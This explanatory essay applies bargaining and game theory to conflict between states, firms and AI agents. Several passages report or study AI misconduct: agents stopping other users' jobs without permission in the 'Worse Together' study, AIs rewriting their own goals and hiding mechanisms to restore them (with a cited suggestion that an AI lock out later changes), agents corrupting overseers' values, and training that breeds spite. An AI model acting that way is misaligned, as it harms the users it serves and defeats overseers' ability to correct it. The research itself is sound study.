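| 80% | 55.2 | Commits | 20% |
| 100% | 59 | Commits | 0% |

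A starts making the threat once B is about 53% likely to believe it, and the risk of war then jumps from zero to almost 50%. The risk returns to zero only when B is certain to believe the threat. If B can also make commitments, war is possible even then, because both may commit before either has seen the other's commitment.

Promises may need to be more credible than threats. In the two-year example, the most that B could promise without doing worse than war is 70. If B keeps that promise with probability *c* and otherwise gives A 10, peace is worth 100 + 70*c* + 10(1 − *c*) to A. This reaches 150 only when *c* is at least two-thirds. Commitments that are 60% reliable would therefore make A's threat worthwhile in the threat example, but would not let B's promise prevent war in the two-year example. These thresholds come from numbers I chose for illustration, and in other cases promises could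 become useful before threats do.

### Making a clash less destructive

A coin toss would avoid the clash, but A and B may both refuse it if each expects the other to back down, like the companies with rival file formats. Even a side that expects to lose may claim to expect victory to get better terms. The theorem about conditional commitments doesn't help with this, because it allows almost any division and gives the parties no way to choose one.

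Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, propose looking for changes to a game that leave everyone at least as well off, however the original game would have gone. The parties send representatives to play for them and jointly instruct them to ignore some options and value the outcomes differently. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the idea to other choices between games. Whether two players would be better off playing Chicken or taking $5 each depends on how they would play Chicken, but they can rank some pairs of games without knowing how they would play them.

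A drawback of using representatives is that each party must be able to see that the other's representative is following its new instructions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) instead uses promises that anyone can check afterwards by watching what the players do. A court could enforce such promises, or a player that broke one could lose its reputation.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Each player can dare or swerve, and the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. Conceding produces the highest combined payoff of any outcome, but the second player would never do it, because swerving always gives them more.

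Before playing, the two players sign a binding agreement. Each will secretly write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and what they write will decide what they do in the game and who pays whom.

| What they write | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first writes "dare" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second writes "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
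| Both write "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only the first player writes "dare", the second concedes and the first pays the second 3, which changes their payoffs from 8 and 0 to 5 and 3. If both write "dare", a lottery decides whether they clash, with a 5 in 12 chance, or both swerve.

Each payoff under the agreement is half the original plus 2.5. This halves every gap between payoffs, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. A player who expected to win the original game can expect to win this one too, and no outcome is worse for anyone. The argument depends on people playing two games with the same structure in the same way. A player who became bolder because a clash was less frightening could undo the benefit.

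A fallback that changes the incentives needs more careful design. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers programs that renegotiate when their demands clash, replacing the bad outcome with one that both sides prefer. Suppose two clashing demands for 59 became an even split. Demanding 59 would then carry no risk against a partner with the same kind of program, so both would always do it. This is harmless if they only meet each other, but an agent in the habit of demanding 59 could end up at war with one that can't renegotiate.

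In ordinary Chicken, where players can't concede, every outcome except a clash is worth 6 in total, so even side payments can't produce a safe improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest involving an outsider. The players promise that if both write "dare", they will swerve instead and pay the outsider 24 between them, which leaves each with −9, the same as in a clash. They sell this promise to the outsider in advance and share the price.

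An outsider who expects each player to write "dare" one time in six would pay up to 24 × 1/36, or about 0.67. The players are better off by that amount whatever happens, and they never clash. But the outsider must have no influence over how they play, and the price must not change how they play. The players also need a way to guarantee the payment of 24, which two hostile states may not have.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each of seven sizes to find out how often safe improvements exist. Allowing side payments made improvements of the kind in the table much more common and much larger. Side payments also tended to make it harder to choose between improvements, because they can shift the gains from one player to the other. Each player may then insist on the improvement it likes best, and if neither gives way, they play the original game.

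## What if no agreement is acceptable to both sides?

In the conflicts described so far, both sides would have preferred some deal to fighting if they had known all the facts and been able to rely on each other's promises. For some pairs of goals, there may be no such deal even then.

Wanting different things doesn't usually rule out an agreement. If one company wants a valley for its copper and another wants it for grazing, they will probably agree more easily than two companies that both want the copper. Even two sides that want the same thing can often split it. Agreement is harder when a side has preferences about the other side or the bargain itself, such as wanting a rival to lose or refusing to give up a piece of land at any price.

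### Prizes that can't be divided

Suppose the prize of 100 is a holy site that neither side will share. If one side gets the site, the other gets nothing and would rather fight. Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize could, in principle, lead rational states to war.

Powell replies that both sides would still prefer drawing lots to fighting, as in the coin toss described earlier, because war is itself a lottery for the site, with added losses from the fighting. The draw can match any odds of victory. If A would win a war 70% of the time, a draw with those odds is worth 70 to A and 30 to B, while war is worth only 60 to A and 20 to B. The same reasoning applies to leaders who like taking risks, since they can gamble on the draw instead of on a war.

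Powell argues that the real obstacle is holding the loser to the result, which is a commitment problem like those in the previous section. But if the winner of a draw with even odds pays the loser between 40 and 60, in instalments that stop if fighting starts, neither side gains by going to war.

The argument assumes both sides agree on the odds. If both are too optimistic, there may be no draw that both prefer to war. The argument also assumes both sides care only about who ends up with the site and how much the fighting destroys. It can fail if one side enjoys fighting for its own sake, or if believers think drawing lots for a holy site would desecrate it.

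Prizes aren't always indivisible by nature. Powell cites Hassner, who argues that people come to see disputed territory as indivisible as the dispute drags on. He also cites Goddard, who argues that whether territory is indivisible depends on how each side justifies its claim. A skilled advocate could therefore make a compromise harder for their own side to accept.

### When each side wants the other to lose

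Spite can rule out a deal even when the prize is easy to divide. In the earlier example of a divisible prize of 100, suppose that each side values an outcome at its own share minus *s* times the other's share. War still leaves each side with 40 on average, so peace gives them an extra 20 to share. A will accept a deal only if A's gain from peace is more than *s* times B's gain.

For example, if *s* is 0.5 and A is offered 45, A gains 5 and B gains 15. A would rather fight, because its gain of 5 is less than 7.5, half of B's gain. In general, each side needs more than (40 + 60*s*)/(1 + *s*) to prefer a deal to fighting.

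| Spite (*s*) | Shares for A that both sides prefer to war | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 to 60 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 46.7 to 53.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.8 | 48.9 to 51.1 | 2.2 |
| 1 | only 50 | 0 |

When *s* is 1, each side insists on gaining at least as much as the other. Only an even split meets both demands, and neither side prefers it to war.

If only A is spiteful, some deal is still acceptable to both sides, because B can give up nearly all of the 20 that peace saves. If both are spiteful, no deal is acceptable to both once A's *s* multiplied by B's reaches 1. Making war more destructive can't change this, because each side counts the other's extra losses as a gain for itself.

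Milder spite still makes it easier for mistakes and secrets to cause a war. Two sides without spite can find a deal even when each puts its chance of winning as high as 60%, but if *s* is 0.5 for both, that limit falls to about 53%.

Clifton also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish the other side forever than accept a settlement other than the one they prefer. If two such agents disagreed about what split was fair, they would clash as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to make one.

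An agent might also value a rival's destruction for its own sake. Suppose A values B's destruction at 50 and can achieve it only by winning a war. War is then worth 40 + 25 = 65 to A, but B will concede at most 60. Drawing lots for the prize wouldn't help, because the loser would survive.

### How training could produce spite

Clifton argues that developers could create spiteful agents by selecting those that do best relative to their opponents. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to make its opponent lose 3. If the developer keeps whichever of the two scores higher, doing this helps the agent be kept, because it improves its score relative to its opponent's by 2. An agent that learned to care only about its lead over its opponent would have an *s* of 1.

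Sabotage helps an agent less when it has many competitors. If a developer compares 100 agents and keeps those that score above average, taking 3 points from one rival lowers the others' average by only about 0.03, so sabotage is no longer worth giving up a point. Changing how agents are scored could remove much of the incentive, and Clifton suggests looking for training environments that reward spiteful preferences. The argument relies on an analogy with evolutionary models, so it shows how spite could arise in AI systems but not how often it does.

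AI systems might also learn such preferences from people. A system that infers what people want from how they behave may copy a grudge that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. A better reasoner might notice that mistake if its goal is to do what people would endorse. But if training has made harming rivals part of an agent's goal, better reasoning will only make it more effective at harming them.

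### When money makes refusal harder

Compensation can settle many disputes over things that can't be divided, but the offer offends some people. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) found that people reacted with moral outrage when asked to consider putting a price on values they held sacred.

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested whether larger offers could overcome this resistance. The researchers surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals that required a painful concession. In one deal, for example, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank. A second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. A third version replaced the money with Palestinians giving up their claim to a right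 of return. This concession changed little in practice, because the original deal already said that Israel would take in no refugees.

Some participants, including 46% of the settlers, were absolutists who thought no benefit to their people could justify the concession. The material offer made them angrier and more supportive of violent opposition, but it made the other participants less hostile. The symbolic concession softened the absolutists' reactions. Among absolutist refugees, for example, it roughly halved the odds that they said they would feel joy at news of a suicide attack. Symbolic concessions didn't seem to make people more confident that a deal would be carried out, so they probably worked by making the terms less offensive.

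People may be more flexible than they say. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that they often accept a trade-off they had called unthinkable once someone presents it as routine or as a tragic choice. *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) objects that research calling such values "pseudo-sacred" relied on what American students said they would do, whereas people in real conflicts have fought and died for their values. But willingness to die for a value doesn't prove that no compromise is possible, and the deals in the 2007 experiments were hypothetical too.

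Atran's interviews with leaders suggest some room for compromise. Mousa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected any peace deal without a right of return. When Atran's team added American aid to the deal, he grew angry and said, "We do not sell ourselves for any amount." But he said an Israeli apology for 1948 would be important as a beginning, though not enough, because people had lost their houses and land. Atran acknowledges that leaders may have been posturing. Negotiators can gain by calling something priceless, so you can't always tell from a refusal what they would accept.

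The political scientist Stephen Walt advises negotiators to avoid moral disputes and bargain over territory, resources and power. Atran thinks they should address the values directly. The experiments support Atran for people with absolute commitments, but the other participants responded to material offers much as Walt would expect.

A more capable mediator could help by predicting which offers will insult people and finding concessions that won't. But one side would still have to be willing to make the concession and, if it is an apology, to mean it.

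### Trading between moral views

Moral disagreement sometimes makes a deal possible. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) includes an example in which two colleagues plan to donate $1,000 each to opposite sides of a gun control campaign. The donations would largely cancel out. Since both colleagues also support Oxfam, they agree to give it the combined $2,000 instead, and both think this does more good.

The trade can work even if both are biased in favour of their own side. Suppose each thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then sees the two planned donations together as equivalent to $500 for their own cause. The trade makes sense to both if each thinks a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

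Ord points out that people make very few trades of this kind and have almost no markets or other systems for arranging them. Agents better at finding partners and explaining their values could probably make many more. But the colleagues could trade only because they agreed about something else. Ord also accepts that under some moral theories there is nothing to gain from such trades, and a person who thinks it is always wrong to abandon a cause might refuse to trade, whatever the benefits.

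Moral trade also gives people a reason to bluff. Someone who doesn't care about guns could announce a large donation to one side just so the other side would pay them not to make it. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns of a worse possibility, in which groups threaten to create what others most want to avoid and some carry out their threats.

### Agents that rewrite their own goals

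Advanced AI systems might be able to change what they want. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes two hypothetical AIs, one that cares only about making paperclips and one that cares only about making thumbtacks. To form an alliance, both rewrite their goals to give paperclips and thumbtacks equal weight. Each expects this to produce more of what it originally wanted. They also have less reason to betray each other, because they now want the same thing.

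As with a jointly built successor, each AI must be able to check that the other isn't cheating, for example by hiding a mechanism that later restores its old goal.

A real change of goals can also go badly. Suppose the two allies meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because under their merged goals the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The first AI agreed to both changes and now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. Miller and colleagues suggest that, during the first change, it should have made itself unwilling to accept any later change that would be a loss under its original goal.

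Agents might also deliberately give themselves preferences that make conflict more likely, which has the same effect as committing to a demand. For example, when two agents are splitting $100, one that has made itself prefer no deal to any share below $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary partner. Two such agents will never agree, because they can't both get $80.

Miller and colleagues use such cases to challenge a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. They argue that an AI surrounded by rivals of similar power would have reason to change its goals, and that its intelligence would affect how it changed them. In a world so competitive that falling slightly behind meant death, the survivors might all end up with nearly the same goals and give up almost everything they originally cared about. They would be better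 off agreeing to limit these changes, but each could gain by cheating. The argument is speculative, but it suggests that greater capability could change an agent's disposition as well as its skill.

Agents may not be able to bargain their way out of every conflict of values. Each side judges a proposed change by the goals it has now, so both must prefer a merger to fighting, as with any other deal. When *s* is 1 for both sides in the prize example, neither has anything to gain by giving up its spite, so their goals would have to change for some reason other than bargaining.

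### Would reflection make values converge?

Careful thought might change what agents want. Some moral disagreements are partly about facts, such as whether a gun law would save lives, and good reasoners with the same evidence should be able to settle the factual part. If there are moral truths that anyone can discover by thinking carefully, as many moral realists believe, better reasoners might agree on those too.

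Understanding an argument doesn't guarantee caring about its conclusion. Miller and colleagues imagine a person trying to persuade a paperclip-making AI not to turn them into paperclips. The person could point out an error in the AI's calculations, but the AI would care about sparing them only if doing so would lead to more paperclips.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, doubt that moral views will fully converge. If moral truths exist, they may be too alien to motivate people. If there are no moral truths, people who start with different values are unlikely to end up with the same very specific values. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a near-best future is more likely to come from partial agreement combined with trade.

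Avoiding war requires much less agreement than creating a near-best future. In the prize example, two sides with very different goals can make a deal as long as neither is too eager for the other to lose. If reflection lowered *s* from 1 to 0.5 on both sides, a range of acceptable deals 6.7 wide would reopen, even if the two sides still disagreed about everything else.

Even complete moral agreement wouldn't give people the same interests. Ord mentions two people, Mary and Susan, who both believe everyone should give special weight to their own family. If a hospital had only one dose of a medicine left, each would want it for her own child.

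## Do AI agents inherit the conflicts of the people they act for?

Suppose Mary and Susan each have a sick child, and each sends an AI agent to ask for the last dose of medicine. If both agents are faithful, they will compete for it as the mothers would have. Mary might admire an agent that gave up the dose because Susan's child was slightly sicker, but she wouldn't send it again. An agent sent to act for someone is a delegate, and the person or organisation it acts for is its principal.

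A faithful delegate also keeps its principal's secrets. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes how to train language models to protect a principal's strategic interests while sharing the information a task requires. A buyer's delegate trained this way would hide the most the buyer would pay, and a seller's delegate would hide the least the seller would accept. However well they reasoned, the delegates could miss a sale that would benefit both sides, for the same reason as the buyer and seller in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

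### Control and cooperation

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study games in which only the agents act, but their actions determine payoffs for their principals too. An agent may fail to serve its principal, which is a problem of control, or the agents may fail to work well together, which is a problem of cooperation. Either failure can come from what the agents want or from how well they pursue it. This gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

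| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's, from opposite (0) to identical (1) |
| Individual capability | How close an agent comes to its best reply to what the others are doing |
| Collective alignment | How closely the agents' preferences match those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's total |
| Collective capability | How much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best total the agents recover |

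Collective capability includes anything that gets the agents to a better outcome, such as binding commitments, norms and institutions, as well as skill at predicting or planning.

In the paper's example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway with a payoff of 6 and a coast road with a payoff of 2. Congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the coast road. Suppose for now that each passenger has exactly the same preferences as their car.

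| | Column takes motorway | Column takes coast road |
|---|---|---|
| **Row takes motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Row takes coast road** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so two obedient, competent cars both take it and get an average payoff of 3. They would average 4 if only one took it. Individual alignment and individual capability both score 1, but collective capability scores 0.

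Collective alignment is 1/3. To calculate it, Sourbut and colleagues rescale each car's payoffs to run from −1 to 1, find the largest gap between a car's payoff and the average for the two cars, and subtract that gap from 1. The largest gap is 2/3, which occurs when the cars split up and the one on the motorway has a rescaled payoff of 1 while the average is 1/3.

As with the traders, an enforceable side payment or a good chance of meeting again could make it worthwhile for the cars to split up.

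An unfaithful delegate can create a conflict that its principal never had. In the original example, the passengers' preferences differ slightly from their cars'. The first passenger gets 4 if the first car takes the coast road and the other takes the motorway, but only 2 if both take the motorway. A faithful car would therefore take the coast road, and the passengers would get 4 and 6. But the first car prefers the motorway, so both cars take it and the passengers get 2 and 3.

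Perfect control over AI agents doesn't limit how bad the result can be for the people they act for. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 99 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 100 while the other player gets 0. Two perfectly obedient and competent agents both defect, because that is the only equilibrium. Each person then gets 1 point instead of 99, a loss of 98 on a scale of 0 to 100. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can come arbitrarily close to the full range of payoffs.

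People with nearly identical interests can also end up with a bad result. If the two sellers in the traveller's dilemma can name any whole-dollar price from $2 to $1,000, their earnings never differ by more than $4, so they agree almost completely about which outcomes are good. Yet the only equilibrium still earns them $2 each instead of $1,000.

When Sourbut and colleagues simulated random games, the principals did better as any of the four measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability in games with about ten outcomes, probably because coordination is easy in games that small. Random games have no courts, reputations or history, so we can't infer from these results which measure matters most for real delegates.

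### One agent for everyone, or one each?

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested AI delegates on more realistic tasks. In each of 77 scenarios, several users wanted something from a shared resource that couldn't satisfy them all. The paper compared a single agent serving every user, called a coordinator, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The separate agents had no common goal, unlike the teams of coders that built the sepsis software.

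In the largest set of budget scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers had computing jobs to run overnight that together needed more than the shared budget. The agents could see each researcher's deadlines and reasons but not the numerical values that the experimenters assigned to the jobs. The table shows the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible total.

| | One agent for everyone | One agent each, with messages | One agent each, without messages |
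|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Many of the agents did nothing, especially in larger teams. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 82% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 25% did in teams of sixteen. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on jobs that never finished.

Other agents interfered too much. The GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A high group score therefore doesn't mean the agents treated every user well.

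The gap between teams and coordinators was smaller when four developers needed to test and merge their software fixes before a deadline. Opus 5 teams delivered 81% of the best achievable value, and the Opus 5 coordinator delivered 92%. Sonnet 5 teams delivered 78%, and the Sonnet 5 coordinator delivered 93%. The teams paid little attention to which fixes were most valuable, whereas the coordinators almost always merged the more valuable ones first.

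In the clinic scenarios, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients on a full calendar, which meant rebooking a routine patient. When the facts that made a case urgent were scattered over several phone calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70% of the time and the coordinator 85%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, teams succeeded 57% of the time and the coordinator 93%. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, GPT-5.6 Sol teams rose to 93% and the coordinator to 97%, but Opus 5 teams did no better.

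In 80% of the scattered cases that Opus 5's agents missed, some agent had every relevant fact by the end, but the team still didn't act on them. The agents often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Private messages didn't help. On the runs that allow a direct comparison, Opus 5 teams did better without them (81%) than with them (70%). Teams without private messages could still share information through patients' notes.

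### Was it a conflict of interest?

The last set of scenarios is the clearest case of poor coordination, because the request at stake was often generous. Darius, for example, has coeliac disease and doesn't want his colleagues to spend their shared dinner budget on an expensive gluten-free meal for him when two side dishes will do. Honouring his request leaves more money for everyone else, yet the teams honoured such requests only about half as often as the coordinator did.

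By the time an agent placed the order, it had almost always been sent the request, but it had read it only 47% to 67% of the time, depending on the model. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases unchanged, 45% succeeded. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73%, without changing what anyone wanted. Putting one agent in charge of checkout hardly helped.

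Clear procedures also closed the gap in the clinic. The most effective set required agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on relevant facts whoever supplied them, and make the booking before ending the call. Success rose from about 71% to 95% for Opus 5 teams, above the coordinator's 84%. But the coordinator didn't get these instructions, so the result doesn't show that separate agents do better than a coordinator with the same instructions.

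The remedies for the budget and software scenarios both coordinated the agents and settled whose work should come first. Teams sharing a computing budget did better at every size when Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with instructions to spend the budget where it would do the most good. In the hardest software scenario, a leader without guidance cut the Opus 5 team's result from 65% to 38%. Telling the agents the release manager's order of priority, without adding a leader, raised the result to 97%, although this figure comes from only five runs. A priority order can resolve a real conflict of interest, provided the people at the bottom accept it.

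In one of the budget scenarios, the four users were in real conflict because their jobs needed 288 million tokens (the units of text that a language model produces) and the budget was 100 million.

| User | Tokens needed | What the user told the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 72 million | The results will decide whether a product launches |
| Viktor | 54 million | Prioritise these, though the later runs add less |
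| Omar | 72 million | Drop as many as you need to |
| Rosa | 90 million | Friday is fine |

Omar and Rosa were willing to accept a delay, and their jobs accounted for 162 million of the 188 million tokens over budget. AI agents that represented them faithfully should have offered to give up those tokens. Nadia and Viktor still wanted 126 million tokens, 26 million more than the budget allowed, and clearer communication could not have removed that shortfall.

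Most of the losses in *Worse Together* therefore look like poor coordination, but that partly reflects the choice of scenarios. The researchers designed the requests to leave room for useful compromises. They also selected clinic scenarios that a single Sonnet 5 agent could handle well, which may have favoured the coordinator. And the users couldn't refuse to share an agent. Viktor might reasonably prefer his own delegate to a coordinator that would drop his jobs for the good of the group, and two rival companies would be even less likely to share a coordinator.

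### Conflicts that no principal would endorse

An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its overseers want. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* considers whether intent alignment would prevent unendorsed conflict, which results from decisions that none of the human principals would endorse after careful reflection. If a government knowingly orders its AI to start an unjustified war, the conflict doesn't count as unendorsed, because the fault lies in what the government wants.

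Faithful agents might end up in such a conflict because separate developers trained them to bargain differently. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* cites research in which Western students' average offers were usually between 42% and 48%, while averages in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. If an AI that had learned to offer 30% met one that had learned to refuse anything below 40%, both principals would get nothing, even though both would have preferred the 30% deal.

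Even so, the second principal might endorse a policy of refusing low offers, because it encourages others to make better ones. The principal would then regret the outcome but not the decision that led to it. The conflict is unendorsed only if the principals also reject the bargaining rules their agents followed.

The same article compares the problem to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Both governments would have considered all-out nuclear war a moral catastrophe, and both would probably have preferred complete surrender to it, but they still came close to war. This is good evidence that two sides can agree that an outcome would be a disaster and still come close to it. However, the crisis ended peacefully after leaders who saw the danger made a deal.

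That supports the reply that a good adviser would warn its principal. An agent that shares its principal's goals should check before doing anything irreversible, and a capable one should foresee that two bargaining rules will clash. In the ultimatum game, the second agent could report the 30% offer and ask whether to accept it. This would prevent many conflicts caused by agents misunderstanding what their principals want.

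But people often delegate because they don't want to be asked. In the dinner scenario, Darius told his assistant to make any decisions that came up without waiting for him. A crisis between fast AI systems might not leave time to ask, and a catastrophe might cut the systems off from their overseers. The Center on Long-Term Risk also describes agents locked into designs that can't share secrets or make reliable promises, and agents that unintentionally corrupt their overseers' values. An adviser that had corrupted its principal's values might get approval for a conflict the principal would once have rejected.

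A warning also helps only if the principal can usefully act on it. If both cars warn their passengers about the traffic, each passenger should still choose the motorway. For the same reason, a country whose rival will be much stronger next year may attack now, even after a clear warning of the dangers.

The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that every bargaining rule favours somebody, so choosing a rule is another bargaining problem. It accepts that advanced agents might work out a fair rule together, but suggests that developers agree on compatible rules or build a joint system early, while they still can't tell who would gain from which arrangement. If that is right, better forecasting could make agreement harder, because a developer that knew which rule favoured it would have a reason to hold out for it.

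### What delegation could improve

Delegates could also find agreements that their principals would never have time to look for. A company with thousands of small suppliers can't afford to send a person to negotiate with each one. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) argues that AI agents could extend bargaining to these suppliers, but warns that systematic errors would spread in the same way as the gains. An agent that gives away $100 too much in each negotiation would cost the company $1 million over 10,000 contracts.

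A delegate may also handle a dispute more calmly than its principal. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which people were fairer in bargaining games when they acted through a programmed agent. Perhaps writing instructions in advance makes people think about what they consider fair, whereas someone facing an insulting offer may want to punish whoever made it. A delegate can ignore the insult and ask for better terms.

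But a delegate can set aside its principal's anger only if the principal doesn't endorse that anger. If the principal would reject any payment for sacred land, a faithful delegate has to reject it too, although it could still look for a symbolic concession.

How much control the principal keeps may also matter. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) distinguishes an adviser that makes recommendations, a coach that comments on the user's own proposals, and a delegate that acts alone. An adviser or coach gives an angry principal a chance to reconsider, but the principal can also ignore good advice.

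### Why principals might choose tougher delegates

Sometimes a principal can gain by sending a delegate who wants something different from what the principal wants. Economists call this strategic delegation. In the standard example, which Chatterjee and Saha describe, owners reward managers for sales instead of profit in order to take business from rivals.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is 90 minus the total number of units that both firms sell. If both managers maximise profit, each firm sells 30 units and earns 900. Now suppose an owner can make a manager value every unit sold as if it brought in an extra 18, and that the rival can see this. The owners' profits, leaving aside the managers' pay, are as follows:

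| | Column rewards profit | Column rewards sales |
|---|---|---|
| **Row rewards profit** | 900, 900 | 576, 1,008 |
| **Row rewards sales** | 1,008, 576 | 648, 648 |

An aggressive manager is better for each owner whatever the other does, because the rival sells less when it expects to face one. So both owners choose aggressive managers and earn 648 instead of 900. The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma even before their delegates start work. (Their customers benefit, because the price falls.)

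In *Delegation of Bargaining and Power*, Segendorff studies two principals whose agents negotiate over a public good, such as two countries deciding how much each will spend to clean up a shared river. In equilibrium, both principals appoint agents who care relatively little about the good and give them full power to decide what their side will contribute if the talks fail. At least one principal ends up worse off because both can delegate.

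Tougher delegates don't always cause talks to break down. In Lamprecht and Thum's model, negotiators whose decision rules are hidden from the other side always reach an agreement but provide too little of the public good. Hiding a delegate's rules can still benefit the side that responds to an offer, even when both sides use delegates.

Toughness is riskier if the alternative to a deal is war. In the example with a prize of 100, even odds and costs of 10 each, suppose A sends a delegate that counts only half of A's cost of fighting. The delegate expects 45 from war, so the range of possible deals shrinks from 40–60 to 45–60, and the midpoint moves from 50 to 52.5 in A's favour. If B does the same, the range becomes 45–55 and the midpoint returns to 50. Neither principal has gained, and as with mild spite, the narrower range leaves less room for error. The delegates can't reach a deal if each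 puts its own side's chance of winning above 55%.

These delegates are imperfectly aligned with their principals by Sourbut and colleagues' measures. But if B keeps a tough delegate, A would lose by switching to a faithful one, because the midpoint would move to 47.5. Making agents more faithful won't remove this problem if their principals chose the mismatch on purpose.

A tough delegate changes the other side's behaviour only if the other side believes it is tough. AI agents' instructions are easy to rewrite and hard for outsiders to check, so the other side may not believe a claim that an agent can't compromise. Tools that let agents inspect each other would make such claims easier to prove. But two principals could also use these tools to agree to send faithful delegates, if they do so before either has committed to a tougher one.

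## What happens when one party is much more capable than the other?

The rival firms and countries in the last examples were evenly matched, so each had to take account of the other. A much stronger party may not need to. Hume, who described the two farmers failing to help each other harvest, thought justice depends on a rough balance of power.

Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak ever to "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing, because they would have to hand over whatever we wanted. *Hume on Resentment* points out that such creatures could still understand orders and resent their position. Reasoning well wouldn't help them unless it also gave them some power. Hume thought people had this relationship with animals, and that European colonists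 had been tempted to imagine they had it with Native Americans.

The philosopher David Gauthier reached a similar limit in 1986, when he tried to derive morality from self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that Gauthier's agents become disposed to keep agreements with others who do the same, because they all gain from the resulting cooperation. They must also start bargaining from positions that nobody reached by making others worse off. But a purely self-interested agent has no reason to bargain with someone who can neither contribute anything nor cause trouble. It's also hard to see why a strong agent would accept the condition on starting positions when it could safely rob the other party.

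### What trade guarantees

A weak party usually has something to contribute, even to someone who is better at everything. Suppose that in a day A can make 20 tools or grow 20 sacks of grain, while B can make 1 tool or grow 4 sacks. A gives up 1 sack for each tool it makes, but B gives up 4. If B grows grain all day and swaps the 4 sacks for 2 of A's tools, B gets twice as many tools as it could have made. A gives up growing 2 sacks to make those tools and receives 4. Economists call this comparative advantage. Both can gain however far ahead A is, as long as A's time is limited and the two give up different amounts of grain to make a tool.

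That result compares trading with not trading, but A may also be able to take B's farm. Suppose A can run copies of itself, each using electricity worth 5 sacks a day. A copy working B's land would grow 20 sacks a day, leaving A with 15, whereas trading with B brings A only 2. A would therefore gain more by seizing the farm unless taking and holding it cost more than 13 sacks a day.

Copies would also compete with B for work. Each copy does five times as much farm work as B and is paid 5 sacks a day, so no employer would pay B more than 1 sack. If B needs 2 sacks a day to live, B can't survive on wages, even though an employer and B would both gain from each day's work.

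But as a landowner, B could rent the farm to one of the copies for up to 15 sacks a day. The gap in ability could make B rich or leave B to starve, depending on whether B's property is secure.

### Peace on the stronger side's terms

If A can take things by force, B's share depends on how well B could fight. In the example with a prize of 100 and costs of 10 each, the possible deals change like this as B gets weaker:

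| B's chance of winning | What B expects from war | Shares for B that both sides prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 30% | 20 | 20 to 40 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 to 20 |
| 1% | −9 | 0 to 11 |

Once B's chance of winning falls below 10%, B would rather hand over the whole prize than fight. If A can make a final offer, B will get next to nothing. B's only leverage is that A would also lose something by fighting, and greater capability could reduce that loss too. If A's loss from fighting fell from 10 to 1, A would concede at most 2 to a B with a 1% chance of winning.

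A large gap in capability can bring peace, with no fighting or waste, and still be a disaster for the weaker side. The period when the gap is growing may also be dangerous, because a side that sees its power slipping away has a reason to attack early.

### Extortion that looks like cooperation

Both sides can gain from a deal even when one exploits the other. The stronger side may take almost all the gain because the weaker side has no good alternative or doesn't realise it could get more. From the outside, this looks like ordinary voluntary cooperation.

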